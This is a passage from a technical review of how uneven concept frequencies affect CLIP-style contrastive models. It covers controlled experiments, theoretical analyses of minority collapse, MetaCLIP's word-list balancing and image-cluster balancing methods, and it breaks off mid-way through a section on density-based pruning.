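In the controlled runs, CLIP and the classifier used the same image encoder, a ResNet-50, and the same light image augmentation. Like CLIP, the classifier compared unit-length vectors and used a learned temperature. But CLIP trained for 32 passes over the data in batches of 1,024, while the classifier trained for 90 passes in batches of 256 with a different learning-rate schedule. They also used different optimisers, AdamW for CLIP and stochastic gradient descent for the classifier, and Wen and colleagues note that Adam may itself work better on long-tailed data.

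The study first varied the captions of ImageNet-Captions while keeping the images fixed. The plainest captions were templates such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the richest combined each photograph's title, description and tags. Richer text raised accuracy and made it depend less on class frequency. Sparse natural captions did little better than templates, perhaps because they add little to the class name. Even with templates, CLIP's predictions depended less on class frequency than the classifier's did, so rich captions cannot fully explain CLIP's tolerance of uneven data.

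The next runs tested the images, using versions of LAIONet cut to the size of ImageNet-Captions, about 450,000 pairs. One version also matched the class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy depended less on class frequency with this version than with the more uneven ones, which means that severe imbalance does hurt CLIP. Comparing this version with ImageNet-Captions shows the effect of replacing ImageNet's images with web images. The web images lowered accuracy, and they weakened the link between accuracy and class frequency only when the model used a text encoder already trained with CLIP.

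Other versions changed how closely a caption had to match the dictionary definition of its class. Looser matching let in more varied images and weakened the link with frequency. Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker link to the variety within each class, though looser matching can also let in more mislabelled images and change the class counts.

To test the effect of scale, the researchers trained on random subsets of LAIONet, ranging from 1/32 of the data to all of it. Random sampling kept the class proportions roughly constant. As the subsets grew, accuracy rose and depended less on how often each class appeared. A larger corpus can therefore reduce the harm from imbalance without becoming more balanced, although the larger subsets also gave the model more training steps and more examples of each rare class.

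A frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP gave similar benefits with less data. Training that encoder further removed most of the benefit, and a frozen RoBERTa encoder, trained on text alone, made results worse.

The last factor was the presence of concepts outside the test classes. Wen and colleagues compared models trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet-Captions with models trained on an equally large subset spread over all the classes, testing them on the same 100 classes. The wider subset has far fewer images of each tested class, yet it weakened the link with class frequency for both CLIP and the classifier. A rank correlation over 100 classes has a standard error of about 0.1, so small differences here could be due to chance. On YFCC15M, CLIP also benefited from the roughly 12 million pairs that name no ImageNet class, which the classifier could not use because they have no label.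 Adding these pairs increases the amount of data as well as the range of concepts, so the benefit may not come from the wider range alone.

### A classification task that changes with every batch

Template captions remove nearly everything that language adds, yet CLIP's predictions were still less biased than the classifier's. Wen and colleagues traced the remaining gap to the set of classes each model chooses from during training. An ImageNet classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step. CLIP compares each image only with the classes in its batch, which number about 600 in a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions and differ from one batch to the next.

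This matters for rare classes because the classifier compares each class's vector with every image in the dataset. Images of the class pull its vector closer, and all the others push it away. Suppose a dataset has 450,000 images, with 1,000 in one class and 10 in another. In one pass through the data, the common class gets 449 pushes for each pull, and the rare class gets about 45,000.

CLIP compares a caption only with the images in its own batch. Training pulls each caption towards its one matching image and pushes it away from the other 1,023, so the common and rare classes both get about 1,000 pushes per pull. The rare class still gets a hundred times fewer pulls than the common one, but its ratio of pushes to pulls no longer depends on its frequency. These counts overstate the imbalance in the classifier, because each push is weighted by the probability the model assigns to the wrong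 answer.

Wen and colleagues describe the effect in terms of competition between classes. When the correct class is rare, a small set of options leaves out most of the common classes, so the model can focus on recognising the rare one. When the correct class is common, the small set keeps the model from separating the common classes more than necessary.

They tested this by giving the classifier a changing set of classes to choose from too. Each step used the classes in the batch, plus randomly drawn ones if there were too few. They tried sets of 50, 100, 200, 500 and all 1,000 classes. Smaller sets did most to stop the classifier from favouring common classes, and medium-sized sets also raised accuracy. About 100 classes worked best on ImageNet-Captions, and the classifier then tolerated imbalance about as well as CLIP trained on template captions. This is the study's strongest evidence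 of a cause, because the images, labels and optimiser stayed the same.

Sampling the extra classes in proportion to their frequency worked slightly better than sampling them uniformly. Wen and colleagues suggest that both methods reduce bias, but that sampling by frequency helps the model learn better image vectors.

Larger CLIP batches contain more classes, so they should bring back some of the competition, but Wen and colleagues saw no noticeable effect when they increased the batch size. A possible reason is that the ratio of pushes to pulls is the same for common and rare classes at any batch size.

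### Classes with one image or none

CLIP's tolerance of uneven data has limits. Wen and colleagues cut between 5 and 500 classes of ImageNet-Captions down to a single image each, or removed them entirely. CLIP models trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. Models that used a frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP did much better, but that encoder had been trained on 400 million other image-text pairs, which probably included many of the missing classes.

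Giving a classifier the same text encoder's vectors for the class names helped on very few of the missing classes. When Wen and colleagues also limited the classes it could choose from at each training step, it generalised about as well as CLIP with the frozen encoder.

Wen and colleagues also applied the idea to DINO, a method that learns from images without captions or labels. In DINO, one network learns to match another network's assignment of an image to 65,536 prototypes, learned vectors that act much like classes. On uneven data, many prototypes can become nearly identical, so they had DINO use a random selection of prototypes at each step. They measured the quality of the resulting image vectors by training a simple classifier on them for each of 12 tests.

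| Training images | Prototypes in total | Prototypes used per step | Average score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65,536 | 65,536 | 60.8 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 65,536 | 56.7 |
| LAIONet | 16,384 | 16,384 | 57.1 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 1,024 | 58.0 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 4,096 | 59.1 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 16,384 | 60.0 |

Using a changing random selection of prototypes recovered 3.3 of the 4.1 points lost by moving from ImageNet to LAIONet. Reducing the number of prototypes alone recovered only 0.4, so changing the selection matters more than using fewer. On CIFAR-100, the best LAIONet model outperformed the ImageNet one, 63.9% to 62.9%. These scores measure general usefulness and do not show performance on rare and common content separately.

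### Why frequency can look both weak and strong

These weak correlations seem to conflict with the log-linear relation between frequency and accuracy. Most of the conflict comes from binning, which hides the variation between individual concepts. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy within bins and dropped bins with very few concepts. Parashar and colleagues also grouped classes by frequency, and found a strong correlation for ImageNet classes in models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. Wen and colleagues analysed the same classes and corpora without grouping the classes, and found a weak correlation.

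When Wen and colleagues grouped their own results by frequency, average accuracy was again lower for rare classes, and accuracy varied widely within every group. The classes and corpus were the same as before, so binning alone can make a weak relation look strong. They report no correlation for the grouped results, so the exact size of binning's effect is unknown. In slides for a talk, *A study of CLIP on model robustness and data imbalance*, Wen (2024) accepts that a weak overall trend remains.

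The choice of classes also accounts for part of the difference. Wen and colleagues found that even models trained on at least 400 million pairs depended more on frequency for bird species, flowers and satellite images than for most other subjects. Udandarao and colleagues included all three in their 17 classification tests.

Results for very rare classes also differ between the two studies. In YFCC15M, 29 ImageNet classes have fewer than ten matching captions. Wen and colleagues list a CLIP model's accuracy on each, which ranges from 0% to 100% and averages 48%. The model's accuracy was also 48% on the Kuvasz, a dog breed with no matching captions. In the wider set of tests, the YFCC15M model that Udandarao and colleagues examined averaged only 25% on concepts with 1–10 matched pairs. The counting rules differ and the encoders may too, but many ImageNet classes are evidently easy to recognise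 despite being rare.

Both studies include CC12M, YFCC15M and LAION-400M, so the choice of corpus does not explain their disagreement. The corpus does affect the strength of the relation, which is weakest for the largest corpora in both studies.

Counting errors probably have a minor effect. Wen and colleagues counted caption words by simple rules, without the language models that Parashar and colleagues used. On ImageNet, the two sets of counts correlate at about 0.83. If their errors are independent and equal in size, they would reduce a true correlation of 0.45 to about 0.41. On the texture test, the counts correlate at only about 0.5, so weak correlations there are harder to interpret.

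Frequency doesn't explain most of the variation between classes, but similarity between classes appears to explain some of it. Models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs tended to fail on classes that they separated poorly from most others, while those trained on at least 400 million pairs tended to fail on classes with a few very close neighbours. Some of these errors may be impossible to fix with data, since ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

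### How imbalance changes the best arrangement of vectors

Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse how imbalance affects contrastive learning itself, without a supervised classifier for comparison. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, find the arrangement of vectors that minimises the loss. In that arrangement, all examples of a class share one vector, and the angles between class vectors depend on the class proportions. When the classes are equally common, the angles are all equal and the vectors are as far apart as possible.

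With a very large number of mismatched examples, finding the best arrangement for the usual contrastive loss amounts to minimising

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \log \sum_j \lambda_j\, e^{\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau}$$

where λ_i is the share of class i, μ_i is its unit-length vector and τ is the temperature. The proportions act as weights, so separating two rare classes from each other lowers the loss much less than separating either from a common class. Minimising this expression for one common class and two equally rare ones, at a temperature of 1, gives the following angles:

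| Share of the common class | Share of each rare class | Angle between common and rare | Angle between the two rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 120° | 120° |
| 80% | 10% | 145° | 69° |
| 90% | 5% | 162° | 35° |
| 93% | 3.5% | 180° | 0° |

In the last row, the two rare classes have the same vector, so the model can no longer tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues call this minority collapse. They prove that it happens beyond a finite level of imbalance when one class is common and the rest are equally rare. Earlier work on contrastive learning had proved it only in the limit where the rare classes vanish.

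This result depends strongly on temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the same three-class calculation gives collapse only if the common class is about two billion times as frequent as each rare one, which is impossible in a corpus of 400 million pairs. CLIP's training allows the temperature to fall as low as 0.01. Complete collapse is therefore unlikely to explain CLIP's errors on rare concepts, at least under these assumptions.

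### Slower learning of rare features, and pruning

Even if the best arrangement keeps rare classes apart, training may be slow to reach it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning Under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow the weights of a small network during training. Each input in their model is a noisy mixture of a few features, some common and some rare.

Training has three stages. In the first, each neuron's weights grow in the directions of the features, at rates that depend on each feature's frequency, while the response to noise shrinks. In the second, some neurons specialise in a single feature and others learn a mixture. In the third, the weights settle, with each neuron responding strongly to some features and weakly to the rest.

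Imbalance has three effects on the result. A neuron's response to a feature is proportional to that feature's frequency relative to the most common one, so a feature that is a tenth as frequent gets a response about a tenth as strong. Neurons also mix more features. The number mixed grows in proportion to

$$d^{\,1-(\varepsilon_{\min}/\varepsilon_{\max})^2}$$

where d is the number of features and ε_min and ε_max are the lowest and highest frequencies. With equal frequencies the exponent is 0, so the number does not grow with d. If the rarest feature is half as frequent as the most common, the exponent is 0.75, and going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies the number mixed by about 32. Finally, fewer neurons specialise in a single feature, so the network has to be larger to learn them all.

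Liao and colleagues propose pruning as a remedy, adapting a method from earlier work. It prunes neurons, whereas dataset pruning removes training examples. At each step the method switches off a fixed share of the neurons, those with the smallest weights, computes the loss without them, and then updates all the neurons, including the ones switched off. Neurons that respond to rare features tend to have small weights. Switching them off raises the loss on inputs with rare features, which gives those inputs more influence on the update. In the theory, the response to a rare feature can then reach the same order of magnitude as the response to a common one.

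Both theories rest on assumptions that do not hold for CLIP trained on web data. Each uses one encoder for both halves of a pair, while CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. Nguyen and colleagues give every example exactly one class, although a caption may name several things, so their theory cannot account for the benefit Wen and colleagues found from richer captions. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the network can place any example anywhere in the embedding space. CLIP probably recognises rare dog breeds partly because it has learned from pictures of other dogs, and this assumption excludes that effect.

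The full description of the best arrangement also applies only when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the number of classes minus one. CLIP vectors typically have between 512 and 1,024 dimensions, far fewer than the 500,000 entries in MetaCLIP's word list alone. Liao and colleagues do allow several features in one input, but their network has only a single attention head and one further layer. Their results give a reason to try pruning on CLIP but do not show how much it would improve accuracy on rare concepts.

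## CLIP and MetaCLIP: balancing captions against a word list

Wen and colleagues found that severe imbalance still hurts contrastive models, so a curator may want to even out a corpus before training. OpenAI did this for the original CLIP by limiting how many image-text pairs it took for each entry on a list of words and phrases. Researchers at Meta later rebuilt the method as MetaCLIP. In their experiments, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The gains on CIFAR were smaller and less consistent, and accuracy fell on 7 of 26 tests. Balancing by caption words also removes vague captions, so part of the gain probably comes from better pairs rather than a more even spread of concepts.

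### From CLIP's queries to MetaCLIP's word list

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million pairs by searching public web sources for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. They took up to 20,000 pairs per query, which they describe as approximate class balancing. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They added two-word phrases with high pointwise mutual information, the titles of heavily searched Wikipedia articles, and any entries not already on the list from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The queries could have supplied ten billion pairs at the 20,000 limit, so most must have fallen far short of it.

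OpenAI did not release the data or name its sources, so Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, applied the method to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their list has 500,000 entries: 251,465 single words, 100,646 two-word phrases, 86,654 WordNet entries and 61,235 article titles. They had to estimate the cut-offs for phrases and titles because OpenAI never stated them. The list is in English, though a later version of MetaCLIP covers other languages.

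Xu and colleagues first dropped every English caption that contained no entry from the list. This removed about half of the pairs, including many whose text was only a file name or a date. The remaining pool had 1.6 billion pairs and 5.6 billion matches, or 3.5 per caption. About 114,000 entries matched nothing, so the pool covered 77% of the list. The 16,000 entries with more than 20,000 matches each accounted for about 95% of all matches. The most common entry, "of", had 120 million matches, and "photo" had 54 million.

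Xu and colleagues also tried a list of the 500,000 most frequent terms in the captions, but it worked worse than the original. It contained many misspellings and left out words that are rare on the web. Removing words such as "of" and "photo" from the original list made almost no difference, because balancing already limits their influence.

### Which captions survive

The algorithm counts the matches n_e for each entry e and then goes through the pairs one at a time. Every entry in a caption gets an independent chance to select the pair, with probability min(1, t/n_e), where t is a threshold. The pair stays if at least one entry selects it. For a caption that matches the set of entries E, the chance of staying is

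$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_{e\in E}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

With t = 20,000, a word with ten million matches selects each matching pair with probability 20,000/10,000,000, or 0.002. The table shows two more entries with their real counts.

| What the caption matches | Matches in the pool | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| one common word | 10 million | 0.002 |
| five common words | 10 million each | 0.010 |
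| one common word and "olive oil" | 10 million and 58,000 | 0.346 |
| one common word and "bandages" | 10 million and 12,000 | 1 |

A caption's chance of being kept depends mostly on the rarest entry it matches. The algorithm keeps every pair that matches an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches, so it preserves the pool's coverage of the word list.

Common words can appear in more captions than the threshold. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 texts containing "photo" remain, but that is roughly the number selected through "photo" alone. A caption with both "photo" and "bandages" is also kept because it matches "bandages". If the 400 million remaining captions average at least 3.5 matches each, as in the pool, they contain at least 1.4 billion matches. Rare entries account for about 250 million of these, which leaves an average of about 72,000 for each of the 16,000 common entries.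 That is down from 334,000 before balancing but still more than three times the threshold.

The algorithm uses only text, so Xu and colleagues could run it before downloading any images. On the full archive, matching and balancing together removed about 90% of the pairs at that stage.

### Results at a fixed training budget

Every model in the study trained on 12.8 billion samples. With the ViT-B/16 encoder and 400 million pairs, MetaCLIP reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. Using one billion pairs, selected from a larger pool with the same threshold, raised MetaCLIP's score to 72.4%.

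OpenAI had also balanced its corpus, so the 2.5-point lead over CLIP does not measure the benefit of balancing. The lead may come from the source pages, which can matter about as much as balancing. When Xu and colleagues used the same algorithm, with a threshold of 60,000, to select a billion pairs from DataComp's pool, ViT-B/16 reached only 70.7%.

A better test compares corpora that all come from Common Crawl. These results are for ViT-B/32, a faster but less accurate encoder. Its ImageNet accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between repeated runs.

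| Corpus | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| any language | 1.1 billion | 54.1 |
| English | 400 million | 57.4 |
| English, matching the list | 400 million | 60.8 |
| English, matching the list | 1.6 billion | 61.9 |
| English, matching the list, balanced | 400 million | 65.5 |

Balancing adds 4.7 points at equal size, and a model trained on the balanced corpus scores 3.6 points higher than one trained on the full pool. Repetition may explain part of the gain over the full pool. The balanced corpus is drawn from that pool, so it adds no new examples of rare concepts, but the fixed training budget allows 32 passes over it and only 8 over the full pool, so the model sees pairs with rare words four times as often.

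Xu and colleagues also varied the threshold:

| Threshold | ImageNet accuracy, % | Average over 26 tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| 35,000 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| none (1.6 billion pairs) | 61.9 | 56.6 |
| 20,000, resampled during training | 66.1 | 58.5 |

"Demystifying CLIP Data" concludes that OpenAI's threshold of 20,000 works best, but the evidence for that exact value is weak. ImageNet accuracy is almost the same at all three thresholds, and the averages depend on a few erratic tests. On FER-2013, a test of facial expressions, accuracy was 35.9% at a threshold of 20,000 and 23.0% at 35,000. This drop lowers the average by 0.5 points, which is more than the difference between the averages at those two thresholds.

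In the last row, the algorithm draws from the full pool throughout training instead of fixing the corpus in advance. Common words keep about the same share, but the model sees more varied examples of them. It scores 0.6 points higher on ImageNet, which suggests that permanently discarding common pairs slightly hurts performance.

On a larger pool of 10.7 billion pairs, a threshold of 20,000 left one billion pairs, and a much looser threshold of 170,000 left 2.5 billion. ViT-B/16 did nearly as well on ImageNet with the looser threshold (72.1%) as with the stricter one (72.4%). The stricter threshold was better for bird species (77.5% against 71.4%), and the looser one was better for car models (82.9% against 79.3%).

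A suitable threshold depends on the size of the pool. *SynthCLIP* (2024) and *PolyGen* (2026) apply the same algorithm to captions written by language models. These captions are also uneven, since one about a bird often mentions a tree. *SynthCLIP* adjusts the settings to get a corpus of the desired size. *PolyGen* uses a threshold of just 30, which, after duplicates are removed, reduces 100 million captions to 13.1 million.

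### Where the ImageNet gain fails to appear

The gain on ImageNet does not carry over reliably to CIFAR or several other tests. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first three columns compare MetaCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP at 400 million pairs, and the last compares the balanced corpus with the unbalanced pool of 1.6 billion pairs.

| Test | Against CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Against CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Against CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Against the unbalanced pool, ViT-B/32 |
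|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.1 | +2.5 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | +1.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | +5.1 | −1.7 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | +9.7 | +15.2 | +12.6 | +12.6 |
| Cars (car models) | +11.0 | +9.5 | +6.9 | −6.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | +1.0 | +2.6 | +3.7 | −2.8 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −6.7 | −4.0 | −14.7 | −16.7 |

MetaCLIP beats CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only with the smallest encoder, ViT-B/32. Balancing the data improved both scores with that encoder, but Xu and colleagues did not train the larger encoders on the unbalanced pool. CIFAR scores are also erratic. On the same 400 million pairs, ViT-B/32 scored 70.2% on CIFAR-100, while the generally stronger ViT-B/16 scored 66.5%. Training ViT-B/16 on the billion-pair corpus instead raised its CIFAR-100 score by 11.7 points, to 78.2%, and its ImageNet score by 1.6 points.

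Word counts help explain the pattern. Xu and colleagues compared each test with the corpus using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_m T(m)\log\frac{T(m)}{P(m)}$$

where T(m) is the share of test examples in class m and P(m) is the share of all matches in the corpus that belong to that class name. Balancing changes only P, so the change in D shows how much the class names' typical share has moved. For ImageNet, D fell from 6.8 to 5.1. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical share (the geometric mean) rose about 5.5-fold. For CIFAR-100 it barely changed, and for CIFAR-10 it fell by nearly half. For MNIST it fell by a factor of about 110, because "1", "2" and "3" are among the most common entries, each with at least 30 million matches. Balancing a corpus towards rare words therefore moves it closer to ImageNet and further from tests with common class names.

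Shares of class names do not explain every result. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose although its class names became rarer, and accuracy on scenes fell although scene class names became more common. The measure is also unusable for birds and cars, because only one of the 200 bird species and none of the 196 car models had matches.

Xu and colleagues give no COCO result for the unbalanced pool. With ViT-B/16, MetaCLIP scored 48.2% on COCO retrieval when trained on 400 million pairs, against 42.8% for CLIP. MetaCLIP's score rose to 48.9% with the billion-pair corpus and to 50.4% with the looser threshold and 2.5 billion pairs. COCO captions describe mostly common objects, so a corpus that keeps more pairs about common things may suit this test better.

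### Better balance or better captions?

A caption such as "untitled photo" contains only common words, so balancing usually discards it. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate 100 random pairs from the balanced data and 100 from the unbalanced data on a scale from 1 to 5. Balanced pairs averaged 4.41 for how well the caption fitted the image, compared with 3.72 for unbalanced pairs. They also averaged higher for text quality (4.67 against 4.06) and image quality (4.60 against 4.36). Balancing therefore also filters for quality, and the ImageNet gain of 3.6 to 4.7 points comes from both the balance and the filtering.

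A larger gain on social-media data has the same problem. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) resampled captions from Facebook and Instagram, sampling frequent words less often and repeating rare ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's image vectors with ImageNet's labels was 65.4% accurate without resampling and 72.7% accurate with it. Raw social-media captions contain a lot of irrelevant text, so much of this gain may come from removing noise.

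Liang and Larson (2024), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-Text Pair Pruning*, ran a comparison on CC3M that reduces this problem. The dataset's strict cleaning had already removed many poor captions, and they selected half of the remaining pairs in three ways. A random half gave 11.5% on ImageNet, MetaCLIP's algorithm gave 12.9%, and their own method, word-frequency pruning, gave 13.4%. Balancing still helped modestly at equal size, but all three halves did much worse than the full set, which gave 17.4%. They report one result per method, so the half-point difference between the two balancing methods could be chance.

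Word-frequency pruning needs no outside list. It gives each word w a value based on its share f(w) of all words in the captions, and then scores a caption of n words:

$$P(w)=1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f(w)}},\qquad S=\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i)\right)$$

Here t is 10⁻⁷. Liang and Larson keep the captions with the highest scores. P(w) is close to 1 for common words, such as 0.988 for "dog", and lower for rarer ones, such as 0.834 for "barcode", so "a picture of barcode" scores 0.045 and "a picture of dog" scores 0.0075. Words with a share below t get a value of 1, so they do not raise a caption's score.

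Two further tests on CC12M help to show what matters. They also used half of the pairs each time:

| Half selected | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| random | 28.2 |
| highest scores (rarer words) | 29.8 |
| lowest scores (common words) | 21.3 |
| longest captions | 22.6 |

Selecting captions by length did worse than selecting at random, so longer captions do not explain the benefit. Favouring rarer words gained 1.6 points, while favouring common words lost 6.9. Losing coverage of rarer words may therefore hurt more than extra balance helps, although captions with common words may also be vaguer.

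Again, the gain on ImageNet did not extend to every other test. Liang and Larson trained a model on the best 90% of CC12M, then for one pass on the full set. Compared with ordinary training on the full set, ImageNet accuracy rose from 34.8% to 35.5% and CIFAR-10 from 63.3% to 66.9%, but CIFAR-100 fell from 32.3% to 29.6%. COCO image retrieval hardly changed.

*MicroCLIP*, a microscopy study by Ruan, Wei and colleagues (2026), separates balance from caption quality more cleanly. It uses 2.5 million training images of fluorescent cells, each labelled with one of 2,032 combinations of a cell structure and a cell line. It applies MetaCLIP's formula but counts these labels instead of caption words, so the selection cannot favour informative captions. The table shows percentage accuracy for familiar combinations and four kinds of unfamiliar images.

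| Threshold | Familiar combinations | New combinations | New cell lines | New structure labels | New data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8 | 66.6 | 26.6 | 46.8 | 30.1 |
| 50,000 | 98.8 | 64.7 | 28.4 | 47.4 | 39.3 |
| 20,000 | 98.2 | 65.5 | 27.9 | 47.8 | 34.5 |
| 5,000 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 34.1 | 46.1 | 36.5 |

At the strictest threshold, balancing raised accuracy on new cell lines by 7.5 points. It made little difference on familiar combinations, and no threshold was best for every test. These models also trained on about 610,000 general image-text pairs, which could have affected the comparison. Without those pairs, balancing still raised accuracy on new cell lines, from 25.4% to 31.5%, but the gain on the new data source disappeared. Balance can help even when caption quality stays constant, but the benefit depends on how the test images differ from the training images.

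### A theorem on variance reduction

Liu and colleagues offer a statistical reason why balancing might help. They treat word-list curation as a way of adjusting a sample to match known totals, as survey statisticians do with census figures.

Suppose half of all pairs show animals and half show vehicles, and a model's average loss is 1 on animals and 3 on vehicles, so its true average loss is 2. A random sample that happens to contain seven animals and three vehicles would give an estimate of about 1.6. Giving each group half the weight brings the estimate back to about 2. This removes the error due to the uneven sample and leaves only the error due to variation within each group.

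Their theorem covers two sets of known totals, such as one for texts and one for keywords, which the method matches in turn over k steps. With n examples, the main term in their bound on the expected squared error of the adjusted average is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2-\sigma_{\text{gap}}^2}{n} $$

The variance of the quantity is σ₀², so an ordinary average has an error of σ₀²/n. The reduction, σ²_gap, is positive except in a special case. The bound also has a term of order sᵏ/n, where s is a constant below 1, which shrinks as the number of steps k grows. Another term, of order k⁶/n^(3/2) ignoring logarithmic factors, becomes negligible when n is large. In the animal and vehicle example, if the loss has a variance of 1 within each group, the total variance is 2. Matching the group totals removes the variance of 1 between groups, which halves the error.

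To apply this to curation, Liu and colleagues assume that each caption has a single keyword, whereas captions in MetaCLIP's pool match 3.5 entries on average. The theorem also assumes that the target totals are the true ones. A curator who flattens the web's word counts chooses new totals, which changes the quantity being estimated. Flattening may still help on an evenly balanced test like ImageNet, but the theorem does not predict that it will. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, badly wrong totals roughly tripled the squared error of the balanced estimate. MetaCLIP also discards pairs rather than reweighting them, which leaves fewer examples to average over.

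Their own curation experiment used 174,594 pairs from ImageNet-Captions. They reduced the ratio between the most and least common keywords from about 100,000 to less than 100, and zero-shot accuracy improved moderately. However, they trained only small networks on top of existing encoders, so the result is weak evidence about training CLIP from scratch.

### Balanced captions can leave images unbalanced

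Balancing captions doesn't necessarily balance the images, because a caption may not fully describe its image. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni et al., 2024) points out that web captions often don't, with examples such as "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018", which could accompany almost anything. A corpus with balanced captions can therefore keep many photographs of one common subject if their captions contain different rare words.

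Jose and colleagues balanced both the captions and the images. From a pool of 2.3 billion pairs, MetaCLIP's method kept about 900 million per pass. A separate method kept 1.5 billion by grouping similar images into clusters and taking fewer from large clusters. They trained on the 650 million pairs that both methods kept. The overlap would have been about 587 million if the two selections were unrelated, so whether a pair is kept for its caption only weakly predicts whether its image comes from a less crowded group. This is partly because both methods drop some pairs at random.

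| Balancing | ImageNet accuracy, % | COCO image retrieval, recall at 1, % |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80.3 | 42.9 |
| captions only | 80.8 | 43.9 |
| images only | 80.9 | 43.7 |
| captions and images | 81.4 | 45.4 |

The gains from the two kinds of balancing add up, and on COCO the combined gain of 2.5 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains. Balancing captions improves ImageNet results much less than in MetaCLIP, probably because Jose and colleagues started from a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and kept it fixed. They trained only a text encoder and two extra layers on the image side, so balancing could do little to change the image features.

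*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) applies word-list balancing without using captions, so it can include images that have none. It uses MetaCLIP's encoders to find the entries on the 500,000-item list closest to each image, then favours images whose entries are rare. However, it will miscount any concept that MetaCLIP recognises poorly.

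## Balancing by image clusters: how even is best

Several research groups balance a corpus by its images instead of its captions. They cluster similar images and keep a smaller share of the large clusters. In the most detailed test of how even the corpus should be, the best CLIP model was trained on one that was far more even than the web but not completely even. A completely even corpus did almost as well, and how the researchers formed the clusters made a bigger difference than the choice between the two. Balancing also worked much better on image-text pairs that had already passed a quality filter.

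### From images to clusters

K-means groups the image vectors from an already trained encoder. It starts with k points called centroids, assigns each vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stabilise. Pictures of the same thing tend to have similar vectors, so a cluster's size shows roughly how often that thing appears. If one cluster holds a million images of sunsets and another holds a thousand of letter openers, a curator can see the imbalance without reading captions.

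The count is only rough, because k-means tends to split common concepts. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, sorted web images into 10,000 clusters and found that 300 of them showed websites. This happens because k-means minimises the total squared distance between vectors and their centroids. Suppose 5,000 points are spread between 0.9 and 1.1 on a line, with two more at 2 and two at 3. Centroids at 1, 2 and 3 would match the three groups, but k-means instead splits the big group in half and merges the two small ones, because that cuts the total by about two-thirds. A sampler that took equally from every cluster would then take four times as much from the common concept as from each rare one.

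In theory, the density of centroids in d dimensions is proportional to

$$p^{\,d/(d+2)}$$

where p is the density of the data. On a line, a region 1,000 times as dense gets 10 times as many centroids. In 1,024 dimensions it gets about 987 times as many, which leaves clusters of nearly equal size and hides the imbalance.

To fix this, Vo and colleagues run k-means again on the centroids. Centroids of the same common concept lie close together, so later rounds tend to merge them. They used four rounds to select 100 million images from a pool of 743 million, then trained DINOv2, the image-only method behind several of the encoders in this research. They tested the resulting features with a simple classifier on iNaturalist 2018, which covers plant and animal species. Accuracy was 65.9% when DINOv2 was trained on the whole pool, 70.1% after balancing with ordinary k-means and 75.7% with four rounds.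 This is indirect evidence about CLIP, because CLIP also learns from captions.

### Removing near-duplicates

A cluster can also be large because websites copy the same picture. In LAION-440M, a subset of LAION-2B, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (*SemDeDup*, 2023) found one cluster with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another with about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

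Semantic deduplication sorts the images into 50,000 clusters, compares all pairs within each cluster, and keeps one image from each group whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The clusters serve only to save time, since comparing every image with every other would take tens of thousands of times as many comparisons. Removing 37% of LAION-440M left CLIP's ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged and raised its average score over 24 tests. Removing half lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and also halved the amount of training, because every model made 32 passes over its corpus.

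Deduplication evens out a corpus only where the excess consists of copies. It would keep most of a million different photographs of dogs. The method also ignores captions, so it can discard the only informative description of a picture that appears many times.

### Density-based pruning

The next step is to thin out images that are merely similar. In density-based pruning, which Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024) describe in *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, a cluster keeps more pairs if its images vary widely and if few other clusters resemble it. The complexity of cluster j is

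$$C_j=d_{\text{inter},j}\cdot d_{\text{intra},j}$$

Here d_intra is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the cluster's images and its centroid, and d_inter is the average distance from its centroid to the 20 nearest other centroids. A softmax turns complexities into shares of the pruned corpus:

$$P_j=\frac{e^{C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/\tau}}$$

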